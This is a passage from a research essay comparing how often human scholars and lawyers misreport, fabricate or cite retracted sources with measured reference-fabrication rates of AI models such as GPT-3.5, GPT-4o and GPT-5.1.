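Total error rates range from 14.5% to 25%, but serious error rates all fall between 7% and 10%. Some of this agreement must be luck, since the two medical reviews share many studies and the definitions differ slightly. Individual medical studies also vary much more than these averages. Even so, about 8% is a better human baseline for judging an AI system than 17% or 25%, because it depends much less on how a research team treats trivial slips, secondary quotations and claims nobody could verify.

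It is unclear whether scholars in some fields misreport sources more often than those in others. Wakeling and colleagues found in their survey that the share of inappropriate citations ranged from 13.1% in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4% in engineering, but the differences were not statistically significant. They suggest that the results of earlier studies may vary widely because their methods differed. However, the survey included only 98 engineers and 156 respondents from the social sciences and humanities, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between fields.

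### How much the errors matter

A paper can be right even if one of its citations is wrong. Authors add some references out of habit, to credit a colleague, or to satisfy a reviewer, and the argument doesn't depend on them.

In a 2020 study of psychiatric articles, Baethge rated how important each wrong quotation was to the message of the citing paper. He rated 21% as highly important, 74% as of intermediate importance and 5% as negligible. If the same proportions held across medicine, about 3.5% of all quotations would be both wrong and highly important to the citing paper. This estimate is rough because it applies the results of one study in one specialty to all the others. Baethge also found an overall error rate of 40%, the highest among the studies of this kind that Wakeling and colleagues reviewed.

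Misreporting does the most damage when many authors get the same source wrong. Researchers have traced two such cases in detail. They chose both because something had clearly gone wrong, so neither gives an error rate for scholarship in general. Baethge and Jergas exclude studies of single sources from their estimate for that reason.

In 2010 the epidemiologist Andreas Stang published a commentary on the Newcastle–Ottawa scale, a checklist for grading the quality of observational studies. He concluded that the scale was unfit for use in systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question. Other authors had cited the commentary 1,250 times by the end of 2016. For *Case study in major quotation errors* (2018), Stang, Jonas and Poole read a random sample of 100 of the citing papers, 96 of which were systematic reviews. Of these reviews, 94 cited the commentary as if it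 supported using the scale.

Stang and colleagues conclude that the great majority of these authors had not read the commentary, and their explanation is convincing. The scale's creators had described it only on a web page, so anyone who wanted a journal reference for it would find Stang's commentary in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The entry had no abstract, so the only clue to Stang's opinion of the scale was the title, which begins "Critical evaluation".

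Some of the reviews cited other odd sources for the scale. One cited a 1999 paper as having found the scale's items reliable, although the scale was still in development then. Another cited a famous statistics article published at least ten years before the scale appeared.

A reader who trusted the reference would think that an expert had approved a tool he had rejected. A lenient rater might still excuse some of the 94, because many of the authors probably only wanted something to cite when they named the scale and did not mean to claim that Stang had endorsed it.

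The error may also have spread by copying. Stang and colleagues mapped the citations among 1,856 papers that cited the commentary and found nine that the others had cited unusually often. Only one of the nine quoted the commentary directly and correctly. The researchers did not check whether later papers repeated the mistakes of earlier ones, so the map shows only that the error could have spread this way.

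The other case involves a five-sentence letter that *The New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1980. According to Becker's editorial in the *BMJ*, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital inpatients, about a third of whom had received narcotics. They found four cases and said addiction was rare in patients with no history of it, according to CBS News.

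In 2017 Leung and colleagues examined the 608 citations the letter had received. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reports that in 72% of cases the citing authors used the letter as evidence that patients treated with opioids rarely became addicted, and in 81% they did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. That omission matters because the patients had taken opioids during brief hospital stays, while doctors were increasingly prescribing the drugs for chronic pain.

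Many of these authors reported what the letter found but left out the condition that limited it. Mogull's criteria usually treat such a generalization as a minor error, as when a paper reported a result about breast cancer as one about cancer. But the missing condition was important for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe opioids for months. Raters classify an error by how far the claim departs from the source, which can be a poor guide to the harm the error does.

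Leung and colleagues believe that the way authors cited the 1980 letter contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about addiction, according to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*. This is plausible, but counting citations can't establish it. Citations of the letter more than doubled in 1996, which the Association of Health Care Journalists gives as the year the opioid OxyContin entered the market. Enthusiasm for the new drug may have led authors to cite the letter, and the citations may also have added to the enthusiasm. The journal published an editor's note about the letter in 2017, 37 years after it appeared.

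## Wrong, nonexistent and retracted references in scholarship before chatbots

Scholars cited nonexistent works long before chatbots, apparently not often, though nobody has measured the rate. The best-documented cases came from copying and carelessness rather than intent to deceive. References that gave a wrong name, year or page for a real work were far more common. Scholars also kept citing papers after journals retracted them, and in medicine only about one such citation in twenty mentioned the retraction.

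### Wrong details in real references

The usual figure for bibliographic errors in medicine is 38%. It is the median error rate across 66 surveys in *Technical editing of research reports in biomedical journals* (Wager and Middleton, 2008), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Most of the surveys date from the 1990s and early 2000s. They typically counted wrong page numbers as well as wrong titles, so the figure is a poor guide to how often readers failed to find a paper.

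Wager and Middleton also found fewer reference errors where editing was more intensive. Most of the surveys examined published articles, so the authors' drafts probably contained more errors.

A newer count shows how much the results depend on what researchers look for. For *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues collected 113,588 references from computing education papers published since 2021. Their software linked 39,620 of these to records in the digital library of the ACM, a professional society for computer scientists, and then picked out references whose authors didn't seem to match. After removing false matches, the researchers checked 828 by hand. Only 225 had serious errors in the author names, usually missing names. For example, one reference to a brain-imaging study of people writing prose and code left out two of the study's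 six authors. In another 229 cases, the published paper was right and the ACM's copy of the reference was wrong.

The 225 errors amount to about 0.6% of the matched references, but that can't be compared with 38% because Denny and colleagues looked only for author lists that differed substantially from the record. They would have missed a wrong page or year. Their study doesn't show whether authors have become more careful.

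### What repeated misprints show about copying

If dozens of papers give the same wrong page number for a reference, most of their authors must have copied it, because they would hardly all have made the same slip by chance. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003), in *Read before you cite!*, used repeated misprints to estimate how many people consult the papers they cite. They looked at a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 distinct misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

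Their first estimate uses the total number of misprints, T, and the number of distinct ones, D. At least T − D of the authors, or 151, repeated someone else's misprint. If the other 45 all consulted the original, the share who did so is D/T, or 23%.

But someone who makes a new misprint may also have been copying, so Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model. In it, each new author finds the paper in an earlier paper's reference list. The author consults the original with probability R, and otherwise copies the reference along with any misprint in it. Either way, the author makes a new misprint with probability M, so N citations produce about D = MN distinct misprints.

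A new citation contains a misprint if its author has just made one, which has probability M, or has accurately copied an old one, which has probability (1 − R)(1 − M)T/N. Once the share of misprinted citations settles down, these two probabilities must add up to T/N. Solving for R gives:

R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D)

For the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper this comes to 22%, or 17% after correcting for the share not having fully settled. Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that only about 20% of citers read the original.

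In the later *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) applied the method to twelve well-known physics papers. The formula gave values of R from 11% to 58%. When they assumed a single value for all twelve, the median estimate was 18%, with a 95% probability that the true value was below 34%. They expect R to be higher for obscure papers, because more people find those directly. For a paper with ten citations, the model implies that about four of the citers consulted it.

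Copying a reference doesn't prove that the author never read the paper. A physicist may read an article and, two years later, take the volume and page from another paper's reference list. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original, so someone who had the original had little reason to copy. This is plausible for an author with the paper on the desk, but not for one who read it in a library years earlier. They also define a "reader" generously, as anyone who at least consulted the original or another trusted source for the reference, so R measures where the reference came from, which isn't quite the same as whether the author read the paper.

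Some repeated errors come from authors copying their own earlier references. Simkin and Roychowdhury found that allowing for this raised their first estimate for the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper from 23% to 29%. In an extreme case from Liang and Zhong's *Dissemination network of referencing errors* (2023), 13 papers sharing at least one author repeated the same wrong volume and page between 1999 and 2007. The citation database also adds errors. When Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 recorded misprints against the printed articles, 16 of the references were essentially correct.

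Coincidence is a weaker objection. Some slips are more likely than others, but even if a particular misprint had a 1 in 50 chance of occurring with each mistake, it should have appeared about four times among the 196, not 78.

Liang and Zhong's data raise a further problem for the model. They counted wrong volume and page numbers in citations of the two most cited papers in the world, which biochemists cite for laboratory methods. Lowry's 1951 paper had 1,678 such errors, 649 of them distinct, so D/T is 39%. Laemmli's 1970 paper had 16,622, of which 559 were distinct, so D/T is 3%. It is hard to believe that biochemists consult one of these papers more than ten times as often as the other. Laemmli's paper had about 224,000 citations when the errors were counted. Even if nobody had consulted the original, the model would produce only about 6,800 misprinted citations on average. A very early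 misprint or a wrong entry in a widely used laboratory manual could explain the excess.

The 20% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many scholars read what they cite. But these objections don't undermine the more modest conclusion that authors take many of their references from other papers.

Authors sometimes copy quotations the same way. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a study by Hoerman and Nowicke of how a passage from a book by Ortega was quoted. Cole and Cole had quoted it with three distortions. Of seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the passage, six repeated all three distortions. The sample is tiny, but these authors were passing on wrong words as well as wrong page numbers.

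### Works that never existed

Copying and carelessness can also spread a reference to a work that nobody wrote. The best-known example is "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, supposedly published in 2000 in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*. The publisher Elsevier made up the reference to show authors how to format one. Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired Dutch statistician, noticed it in a journal's guidelines because a former colleague had almost the same name as the first author. He looked for the article and found only a journal with a similar title, which had started in 2002.

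Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, found 398 publications citing the nonexistent Van der Geer article in Web of Science, a major citation database. Nearly 90% were conference papers, and about two thirds of those appeared in Procedia, an Elsevier series of conference proceedings. The citations arose because conference organisers gave authors a template laid out as a complete article, with the Van der Geer reference at the end as a sample. Authors were supposed to replace it with their own references, and some forgot.

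Forgetting to delete a sample doesn't explain why anyone would cite it in the text. Yet eight of the 12 frequently cited papers that Harzing and Kroonenberg could read cited the phantom in support of statements on unrelated topics, including semiconductors and blood pressure. When Harzing (2019) checked newer journal articles in *The phantom reference strikes again*, eight of the 11 she could read did the same. She suspects that numbered references are the cause, perhaps combined with a software bug. In six of those eight articles, the phantom was number 1 in the list. If a leftover sample is first in the list, any sentence that cites [1] will appear to cite it, and neither the author nor the editor will see a strange name in the text.

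The total kept growing. According to the Rutgers University blog Books We Read (2020), Web of Science listed more than 500 citations by late 2019, and Google Scholar, which covers more publications, listed 1,180 in November 2020. ChatGPT was released two years later.

The other well-known phantom reference began as a confusion between real papers. Many researchers credit Gerard Salton, a pioneer of computer search, with the vector space model, which represents documents and queries as lists of numbers and compares them geometrically. *The Most Influential Paper Gerard Salton Never Wrote* (Dubin, 2004) shows that the overview they often cite, "A Vector Space Model for Information Retrieval" (1975), doesn't exist. Some citations place it in one journal and some in another. Salton published an article in each that year, one of them titled "A Vector Space Model for Automatic Indexing", but neither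 was an overview of the model.

Dubin thinks the mistake spread because people assumed that such an overview must exist. They were used to crediting Salton with inventing the model around 1975, so it seemed natural that he had described it then, although his full account came out only in a 1989 book. Some of Salton's own colleagues cited the nonexistent overview, and so did two papers that list Salton as a co-author, published around the time of his death.

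Both phantoms count as fabricated references. The Salton phantom looks a lot like many that AI models invent, because it has a real author, a real journal and a plausible title. The Elsevier phantom is different, since anyone who read the entry would have seen that it had nothing to do with semiconductors.

### How common nonexistent works were

Ordinary misprints make nonexistent references hard to count. Simkin and Roychowdhury at first believed they had citation data for 24,295 papers in the journal *Physical Review D*, but 5,735 of these turned out to be misprinted references to other papers. The misprinted entries had received about 5% of all the citations. A strict database lookup would count every one of them as a nonexistent work, so the pre-2023 share of references that matched no database can't serve as a human fabrication rate.

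The study by Denny and colleagues comes closer to testing Resnik and Hosseini's guess that human fabrication was quite rare. They searched by hand for 464 suspicious references and found provably invented details in 30. All of these were in papers from 2025 and 2026, and none were in papers from 2021 to 2024, which fits the guess. However, when a reference matched no ACM record, the researchers pursued it only if it seemed to cite a computing education venue, so they could have missed inventions elsewhere.

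Harzing and Kroonenberg's numbers also suggest that nonexistent references were rare. The phantom got into fewer than 0.5% of Procedia's nearly 85,000 papers, even though many of the conferences behind them probably did little or no quality control. But that rate covers only one phantom, and others may have gone unnoticed. An author who deliberately invented a plausible, obscure reference would have been much harder to catch than one who left in a publisher's sample.

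Before chatbots, people did invent sources, or at least cite invented ones, so the difference between human and AI fabrication isn't absolute. But the human record offers very little support for excusing an AI system's fabricated references.

### How often scholars cite retracted papers

Citing retracted work was much more common, though how common depends on the denominator. *On the shoulders of fallen giants* (Woo and Walsh, 2024) studied 2,123 retracted articles from many fields and found that 38% to 44% of citations to them came after retraction. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed. Its averages imply a lower share, about 28%, partly because it counted citations only from the calendar year after retraction.

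A few notorious papers attract a large part of the citations to retracted work. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) took a random sample of 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier, and found citation records for 397. Of these, 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. The average was 5.6 such citations, but the median was only one. A single paper received 637 of the 2,210.

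Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, found that only about 0.5% of biomedical papers published from 2000 to 2023, or 103,349 papers, cite a paper retracted in an earlier year.

| What the figure measures | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of retracted articles that came after retraction | 38% to 44% | Woo and Walsh |
| The same, counted from the next calendar year, in PubMed | About 28% | Hsiao and Schneider |
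| Retracted papers with a citation a year or more later | 53% | *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* |
| Biomedical papers that cite a paper in a year after its retraction | About 0.5% | Mohasel Arjomandi |

For judging how often an author makes this mistake, the last row is the most useful. The others mainly show how well retraction works.

Retraction reduces citations. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers, and two years afterwards they received 0.47 times as many. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, a review of articles on molecules that might help diagnose disease, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion because about 30% of the cited articles had more citations after retraction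 than before. The comparison with similar papers is more convincing, since some papers in the review had far longer to collect citations after retraction than before it.

### Ignorance and criticism

Some authors have good reasons to cite a retracted paper, such as to criticise it or to explain why they left it out of a review. Hsiao and Schneider examined 13,252 passages in open-access papers that cited a retracted paper after the year of its retraction, and only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. They found these by searching for words such as "retract" and "withdraw" in or near each citation, looking for citations of the retraction notice, and reading the results to remove false hits. These passages most often cited the paper as related work or as an example of problematic science.

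The search could have missed an author who called a paper "discredited" without mentioning the retraction. But smaller studies give similar results. Schneider and colleagues (2020) studied citations of a clinical trial report that its journal had retracted for falsified data. Hsiao and Schneider report that only five of the 112 later citations, or 4.5%, mentioned the retraction.

An author who doesn't mention a retraction may still know about it, but most authors seem to have cited these papers as though they hadn't been retracted. Hsiao and Schneider found that citations appeared in much the same parts of the text before and after retraction. *Post retraction citations in context* describes a 2010 paper on leadership that its journal retracted in 2014, with a long and detailed notice, after three outside methodologists had examined the data. All 23 citations from 2015 and 2016 that the researchers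 could read used the paper's findings as support.

Researchers mention a retraction much more often when it is widely known. The most famous case is Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, which the journal retracted in full in 2010. According to *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, 360 of the 502 works that cited it between 2011 and 2018 (71.7%) noted the retraction. The two retracted COVID-19 studies that used Surgisphere data fall in between, with about half of the citing articles mentioning it. Critics probably made up a larger share of the people citing these papers, but publicity must also have helped, because authors can't mention a retraction they don't know about.

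### Why retraction notices don't reach authors

An author who seems to have carelessly cited a retracted paper may have finished writing well before the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider cite a median of 224 days between submission and publication in medical journals, and in one case the wait was 1,034 days. They therefore ignore citations from the year of the retraction, though a paper retracted in December can still receive a few innocent citations the following spring.

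Other authors read the paper before its retraction and never look at it again. A researcher with a saved copy has no particular reason to return to the journal's website. Journals sometimes retract very old work, and in 2020 one retracted a paper from 1975.

Checking a paper again doesn't always reveal that it was retracted. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that only 98 of a sample of 120 retracted papers had a clear retraction label on at least one publicly available version. Mohasel Arjomandi compared PubMed with Retraction Watch's database of retractions and found that PubMed marked only 88.8% of the retracted papers that appeared in both. The Retraction Watch database lacked 3,205 papers that PubMed marked as retracted. A careful author who checks one source can therefore still miss a retraction, and so can an AI model that searches the same source.

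Better labels would not help authors who don't open the paper. Woo and Walsh found that citations made after retraction were more likely to come from fields far from the retracted paper's own, and that this tendency was much stronger when the paper had appeared in a prestigious journal. They suggest that authors working outside their own field treat a journal name like *Nature* as reason enough to cite a paper on the right topic. The data can't show what any author read, but this explanation fits well with the evidence that authors copy references.

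It is less clear how much publicity helps in general. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, found that among papers with at least one citation, the more highly cited ones lost a larger share of their citations after retraction, and their retractions attracted more attention. This suggests news of a retraction travels further when the paper is well known. But *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found that retracted articles with frequent news coverage gained more citations afterwards than those with none. Some of these citations may be criticism, and others may come from people who saw the original coverage but not the retraction.

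A few authors may not care whether the work they cite has been retracted. Mohasel Arjomandi found that papers citing retracted work were about three times as likely to be retracted later as other papers from the same journal and year. The link was stronger for papers retracted because they came from paper mills, which are unlikely to check their references for retractions.

Retracted findings can also spread through papers that don't cite the retracted work. Schneider and colleagues identified 35 papers that had described the methods or results of the falsified trial after its retraction, then examined 161 citations of those papers. In 23 of them, the authors relied on information from the trial without citing it directly, so checking their reference lists for retracted papers would not reveal the problem.

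## Citation errors by lawyers working without AI

Nobody seems to have measured how often lawyers misreport the cases they cite. Medicine has dozens of studies of citation errors, but the closest equivalent for legal briefs written before chatbots is a list of 17 slips that Liu and colleagues came across while testing AI citation checkers. The other evidence is a software company's study of large-firm briefs, one study of the cases lawyers leave out, and a few errors traced in detail. Small errors were clearly common, but we can't tell from this evidence how often lawyers credited a case with something it did not decide.

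### Seventeen errors found by accident

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI models could find errors planted in legal briefs. They downloaded 323 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, discarded those with more than 200 citations, and ended up with 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs. They planted errors in half of the excerpts and assumed that the lawyers had made no similar mistakes. If GPT-5 flagged a citation they hadn't altered, they counted it as a false alarm, but some of those citations turned out to be wrong.

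| Error in the original brief | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt case name | 7 | "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe* |
| Wrong volume or page | 5 | Volume 216 for volume 276 |
| Altered quotation | 5 | "jurisdiction over all" for "jurisdiction of all" |

Most of these look like typing slips. A wrong volume number wastes a reader's time, but the case name usually leads to the right decision. The altered quotations are closer to the errors medical researchers count, though none obviously misstates the law. The most substantial alteration shortened "an abrupt and unexpected change" to "an abrupt change".

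One of the five barely counts as an error. A legal brief quoted "egregious or arbitrary" without the square brackets that belonged around each adjective. Since 2017, many lawyers have marked such quotations "(cleaned up)" to show that they have removed brackets, ellipses and other clutter. With that label, the quotation might have passed as correct.

The *Gametek* misquotation, "so theoretical and broad", swaps two words for synonyms, which is exactly how Liu and colleagues made their artificial misquotations. They list it as the lawyer's own error, and they should have been able to identify anything they had planted from their records, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. The misquotation is still the least typical human error on the list.

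Liu and colleagues ran their evaluations on a test set of 390 items, 30% of the full dataset, so it would be a mistake to divide the 17 errors by all 245 briefs or all 1,000 excerpts. The full dataset combined those excerpts with 300 AI-written statements of what cases had decided. If the split was random, about 300 of the test items came from briefs. At the dataset's average of just over four citations per excerpt, these would have contained roughly 1,250 citations, and 17 errors would be about 1.4% of them.

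That figure is a minimum, because Liu and colleagues found the 17 errors only where GPT-5 had flagged them, and GPT-5 missed about half of the wrong page numbers they had planted. They also reviewed only three types of false alarm: supposedly nonexistent cases, mismatched names and misquotations. They did not review the alarms about misstated holdings (what the courts decided), so the list provides no information about the legal equivalent of a major quotation error. They had chosen appellate briefs because they expected the citations to be good, so a hurried filing in a local trial court could easily be worse.

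The list is a little more informative about invented cases, because it contains none. GPT-5 caught every nonexistent citation planted in the test, but all of them referred to series of law reports that don't exist. It would probably have flagged a similarly crude invention by a lawyer, though a plausible one would have been harder to catch. When a sample of n items contains no examples of something, a standard rule puts the 95% upper limit on its true rate at about 3/n. For 1,250 citations that is roughly one in 400, assuming the checker missed nothing and the citations were independent.

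Even that limit may be slightly too low, because Liu and colleagues set aside about twenty ambiguous items, including some cases they could neither find nor rule out. At least one looks like a typing error, since it cites "353 S.E.2 19" and the series is called "S.E.2d".

The made-up 2009 citation in *Gonzalez-Ayala v. United States* is a single example. Such inventions were probably rare, but the sample is too small to distinguish a rate of one in 500 citations from one in 50,000.

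### Briefs from large law firms

Judicata, a legal research company, ran its brief-checking software on nearly 500 briefs that California's 20 largest law firms had filed in the state's courts. *Judging Lawyers* (LLRX, 2018), which republishes the company's account, reports that nearly every brief contained misspelt case names, wrong page numbers and misquotations. Eight of the 20 firms had misspelt the name of the judge who would decide their motion. The firms' clients included Apple, Google and Toyota, so a lack of money presumably did not cause the errors.

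Judicata's finding of errors in "nearly every brief" is compatible with the finding that 1.4% of citations are wrong, because briefs contain many citations. The 323 briefs that Liu and colleagues downloaded averaged about 87 distinct citations each. If 1.4% of citations are wrong and errors occur independently, about 70% of briefs that long will contain at least one. At 4%, the share rises to 97%. Judicata gives no rate per citation, so its result could reflect an error rate of only a few percent.

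Judicata was also advertising its software, and it doesn't explain how the software decided what counted as an error. It says about a third of the misquotations "appear to be intentionally inaccurate", but software that detects a misquotation can't easily show that the lawyer intended it. The company also criticised firms for relying on cases in which the party in their client's position had lost. This may be poor strategy, but it isn't a citation error, because a decision against one defendant can still state a rule that helps another.

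Above the Law, a legal news site, describes Judicata's review of two large firms' briefs in a California Supreme Court case. Both firms made mistakes, though the losing firm made most of them. The mistakes went beyond typos and included citing a case that the court's rules barred anyone from citing and failing to address the precedent on which the court eventually relied. One high-profile case can't show how often such mistakes happen.

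### Missing and outdated cases in trial courts

The closest thing to a systematic sample of ordinary trial-court filings before 2023 measures omissions. In *Bad Briefs, Bad Law, Bad Markets*, Moss (2013) examined employment discrimination cases in which the employer had asked the judge to rule without a trial. To test the quality of briefs objectively, he chose cases in which the employer used the "same-actor" defence, the argument that a manager who hired someone is unlikely to have fired them out of prejudice.

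Judges in the courts Moss studied had accepted this defence in some cases and rejected it in others, so employees' lawyers had helpful cases to cite and, in Moss's view, no excuse for leaving them out. Of 102 briefs for employees, 74 (73%) cited none of those helpful cases. Moss had picked New York and the Chicago region partly because they have many specialist lawyers, so results elsewhere might be worse.

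Employees whose lawyers omitted the helpful cases lost 86% of the motions that judges decided, compared with 42% or 44% for the others (Moss gives both figures). The briefs may not have caused the losses, because a lawyer who can't find the right cases may also take on clients with weak claims. But the omissions seem to have affected the law. Among decisions that discussed the defence, judges accepted it 86% of the time when the employee's brief had not rebutted it and 30% of the time when it had. Later employers could then cite the decisions that accepted it.

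Moss also quotes several briefs that relied on what he calls "long-abrogated" cases, in which courts said that judges should rarely decide discrimination claims without a trial. Moss says this view lost its force after three Supreme Court decisions in 1986, and he suspects that lawyers had copied the passages from old briefs. The label is debatable for two of the cited cases, which date from 1987 and 1989, after those decisions. Moss gives these briefs as examples and does not estimate how common the problem was.

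*Does Lawyering Matter?* used a larger collection, the briefs from 444 federal employment cases, but analysed their language to predict who would win. Neither study checked whether the cited cases supported the lawyers' claims. Moss points out that large studies of briefs became practical only after federal courts moved to electronic filing in the mid-2000s. That only partly explains why law is so far behind medicine, because lawyers had been filing briefs electronically for well over a decade when ChatGPT appeared.

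### How a misparaphrase became a rule in Kansas

In law, unlike in most fields, a misreported source can change what courts require if enough people repeat it. Alsbrook's *Untangling Unreliable Citations* traces an example involving Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets one side in a lawsuit question a company through a representative. The side asking the questions must describe the topics in advance with "reasonable particularity".

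A judge in Kansas described the rule as requiring "painstaking specificity". Other lawyers and judges repeated the phrase without checking the sources behind it, and courts began to hold people suing companies to a stricter standard than the rule sets. Kansas now has conflicting decisions about what the rule requires.

As with the reviews that cited Stang's commentary in support of a scale he had rejected, people passed on a claim without reading the source. But a lawyer who quoted the Kansas judge accurately made no quotation error, and a checker comparing the brief with the cited decision would have passed it. Only someone who followed the citations back to the rule would have found the mistake.

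Alsbrook writes that copying and pasting citations was accepted practice before AI. She also worries about quotations labeled "(cleaned up)". Jack Metzler, the lawyer who proposed the label, wanted it to cover only changes that make a quotation easier to read, but Alsbrook argues that some lawyers and judges now use it to hide substantive changes. The label also replaces the marks that would show where the quotation was changed. She doesn't count how often this happens.

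### Law reviews

Articles in American law reviews should have a low rate of citation errors, because student editors generally check every citation, which is far more than most scientific journals attempt. However, there seems to be no published error rate for law reviews comparable to those for medical journals.

The best-known failure involved data that the students had not checked. In 2008 the *Tulane Law Review* published an article claiming that campaign contributions had influenced justices of the Louisiana Supreme Court. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Law Review Article Accuses Louisana Supreme Court Justices*, a rebuttal found wrong information about 37 of the 186 court opinions in the article, such as how a justice had voted or whether the justice had taken part. The article's authors admitted errors, but one maintained that the corrected data supported broadly the same conclusions.

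The editor-in-chief said that, to his knowledge, nobody had checked the underlying database, which the journal had not printed. So the 20% error rate applies to one dataset and is weak evidence of what cite-checkers miss in footnotes. But the case shows that even a journal that checks every footnote can leave the facts behind an article's main claim unchecked.

Harrison and Mashburn (2015), in *Citations, Justifications, and the Troubled State of Legal Scholarship*, examined how authors and courts used the law review articles they cited. They found that very few relied on the cited article's ideas, reasoning or conclusions. A citation can be accurate even if the cited article did not influence the author's thinking. But if most citations support only minor background points, authors have less reason to read the source carefully.

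### Opponents, judges and the duty of candour

A lawyer's citation errors may be more likely to come to light than a scholar's, because the opposing side has a reason to look for them. Duane Morris' *Citing the Uncitable*, a law firm's guide to California's citation rules, says that careful lawyers check the other side's citations in the hope of catching an improper one. In the California Court of Appeal's *Shayan v. Shakib* (2025), a lawyer filed a brief with numerous fabricated quotations attributed to published decisions. FBT Gibbons' *California Appellate Courts Remind Practioners to Avoid Citing AI Hallucinations* reports that the opposing side spotted them and asked the court to strike the brief. The court did so and fined the lawyer $7,500, rejecting his argument that the errors were clerical.

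Lawyers also owe courts a duty of candour. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, they must disclose a controlling decision that directly contradicts their position if the other side has not mentioned it. Scholars have no comparable rule backed by professional discipline. But the duty still lets lawyers omit some unfavourable cases. Moss found that almost no employers cited the cases rejecting the same-actor defence, and no judge punished them for it. Because the decisions conflicted, the employers could argue that none of the unfavourable ones was controlling.

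These incentives probably affect some errors much more than others. An opponent gains a lot by showing that a case says the opposite of what a brief claims, and almost nothing by pointing out a misspelt name. Lawyers may therefore be more careful than scholars about major errors while being just as careless about minor ones. But lawyers are also trying to win, which gives them a reason most scholars don't have to exaggerate how well a case supports their argument. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) notes that judges were dealing with misquotations and deliberate misrepresentations well before AI. Without a measured error rate, we can't tell which incentive matters more.

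Courts do not give every citation much attention. Bennardo and Chew (2019), in *Citation Stickiness*, studied 325 federal appeals. The briefs cited 23,479 cases and the courts' opinions cited 7,552, of which only 49% had appeared in the briefs, so about one in six of the cases cited by lawyers appeared in an opinion. Judges and their clerks may have read many of the others, but a citation error is less likely to come to light if the court ignores the case.

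Opposing counsel can also miss a fake citation. Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* describes a recent California dispute in which one side cited an invented case called *Twigg*. The other side's lawyer had every reason to check it but copied it into a draft order, which the trial judge signed.

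## How often AI models fabricate references

Liu and colleagues found no invented cases among the errors lawyers made in briefs written before chatbots. When the same researchers had GPT-3.5 draft legal documents, it fabricated about 25% of the cases it cited. Later tests of other models found rates from zero to 98%, all in uncorrected output. The rate depends heavily on the model's size and age, whether it has real documents to copy from, and how obscure the subject is.

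Early fabrication rates were high and already varied with the task. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) summarises them. In 2023 Walters and Wilder tested models on 42 topics from many disciplines and found that GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. In 2024 another team tested references for medical systematic reviews and found rates of 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Google's Bard.

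### Legal drafts by eight versions of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues collected court filings that contained AI fabrications and worked backwards to write 92 prompts that could have produced them. One prompt asked for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a plaintiff pay court fees, listed the plaintiff's reasons, and told the model to cite relevant cases. The researchers gave the prompts to eight models that had each been ChatGPT's free default at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They then looked up more than 8,000 case citations in CourtListener and Westlaw.

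The fabrication rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The difference between the last two rates is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

Liu and colleagues counted a citation as fabricated if the case didn't exist, or if the volume and page belonged to a case with a different name. For example, one citation gave "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at volume 995, page 348 of a series of federal reports, but the decision at that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The definition excludes real cases cited for claims they don't support, so they describe their rates as a lower bound.

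Under the same definition, a real case cited with a mistyped volume number can also count as a fabrication. Three of the 17 slips in the human briefs were wrong volume numbers, so they would probably have counted. Those briefs contained roughly 1,250 citations, which puts the lawyers' rate at about 0.2% by this measure. This estimate is very rough, but it is well below even the best GPT-4o result.

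Newer models also give lawyers more to check, because they put more citations into each document and choose less famous cases. A lawyer may recognise a landmark case but has to look up an obscure one, sometimes in a database that charges for access. A GPT-4o model cited the least famous cases, so obscurity doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o.

Small differences in the fabrication rate per citation can greatly change the chance that a document contains a fabrication. If each model answered each prompt once, the average draft had about 11 citations. If errors are independent, a draft of that length would contain at least one fabrication 13% of the time at the best GPT-4o rate and 53% at GPT-5.1's rate.

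### Scholarly references from memory

Recent models have done much worse when asked for academic papers. *GhostCite* tested 13 models by requesting 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in each of 40 areas of computer science. The researchers extracted 331,809 references from the answers and counted one as fabricated if its title was less than 90% similar to any title they could find. They checked 400 of these by hand and agreed with the software on 392.

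| Model | Released | References fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 14.2% |
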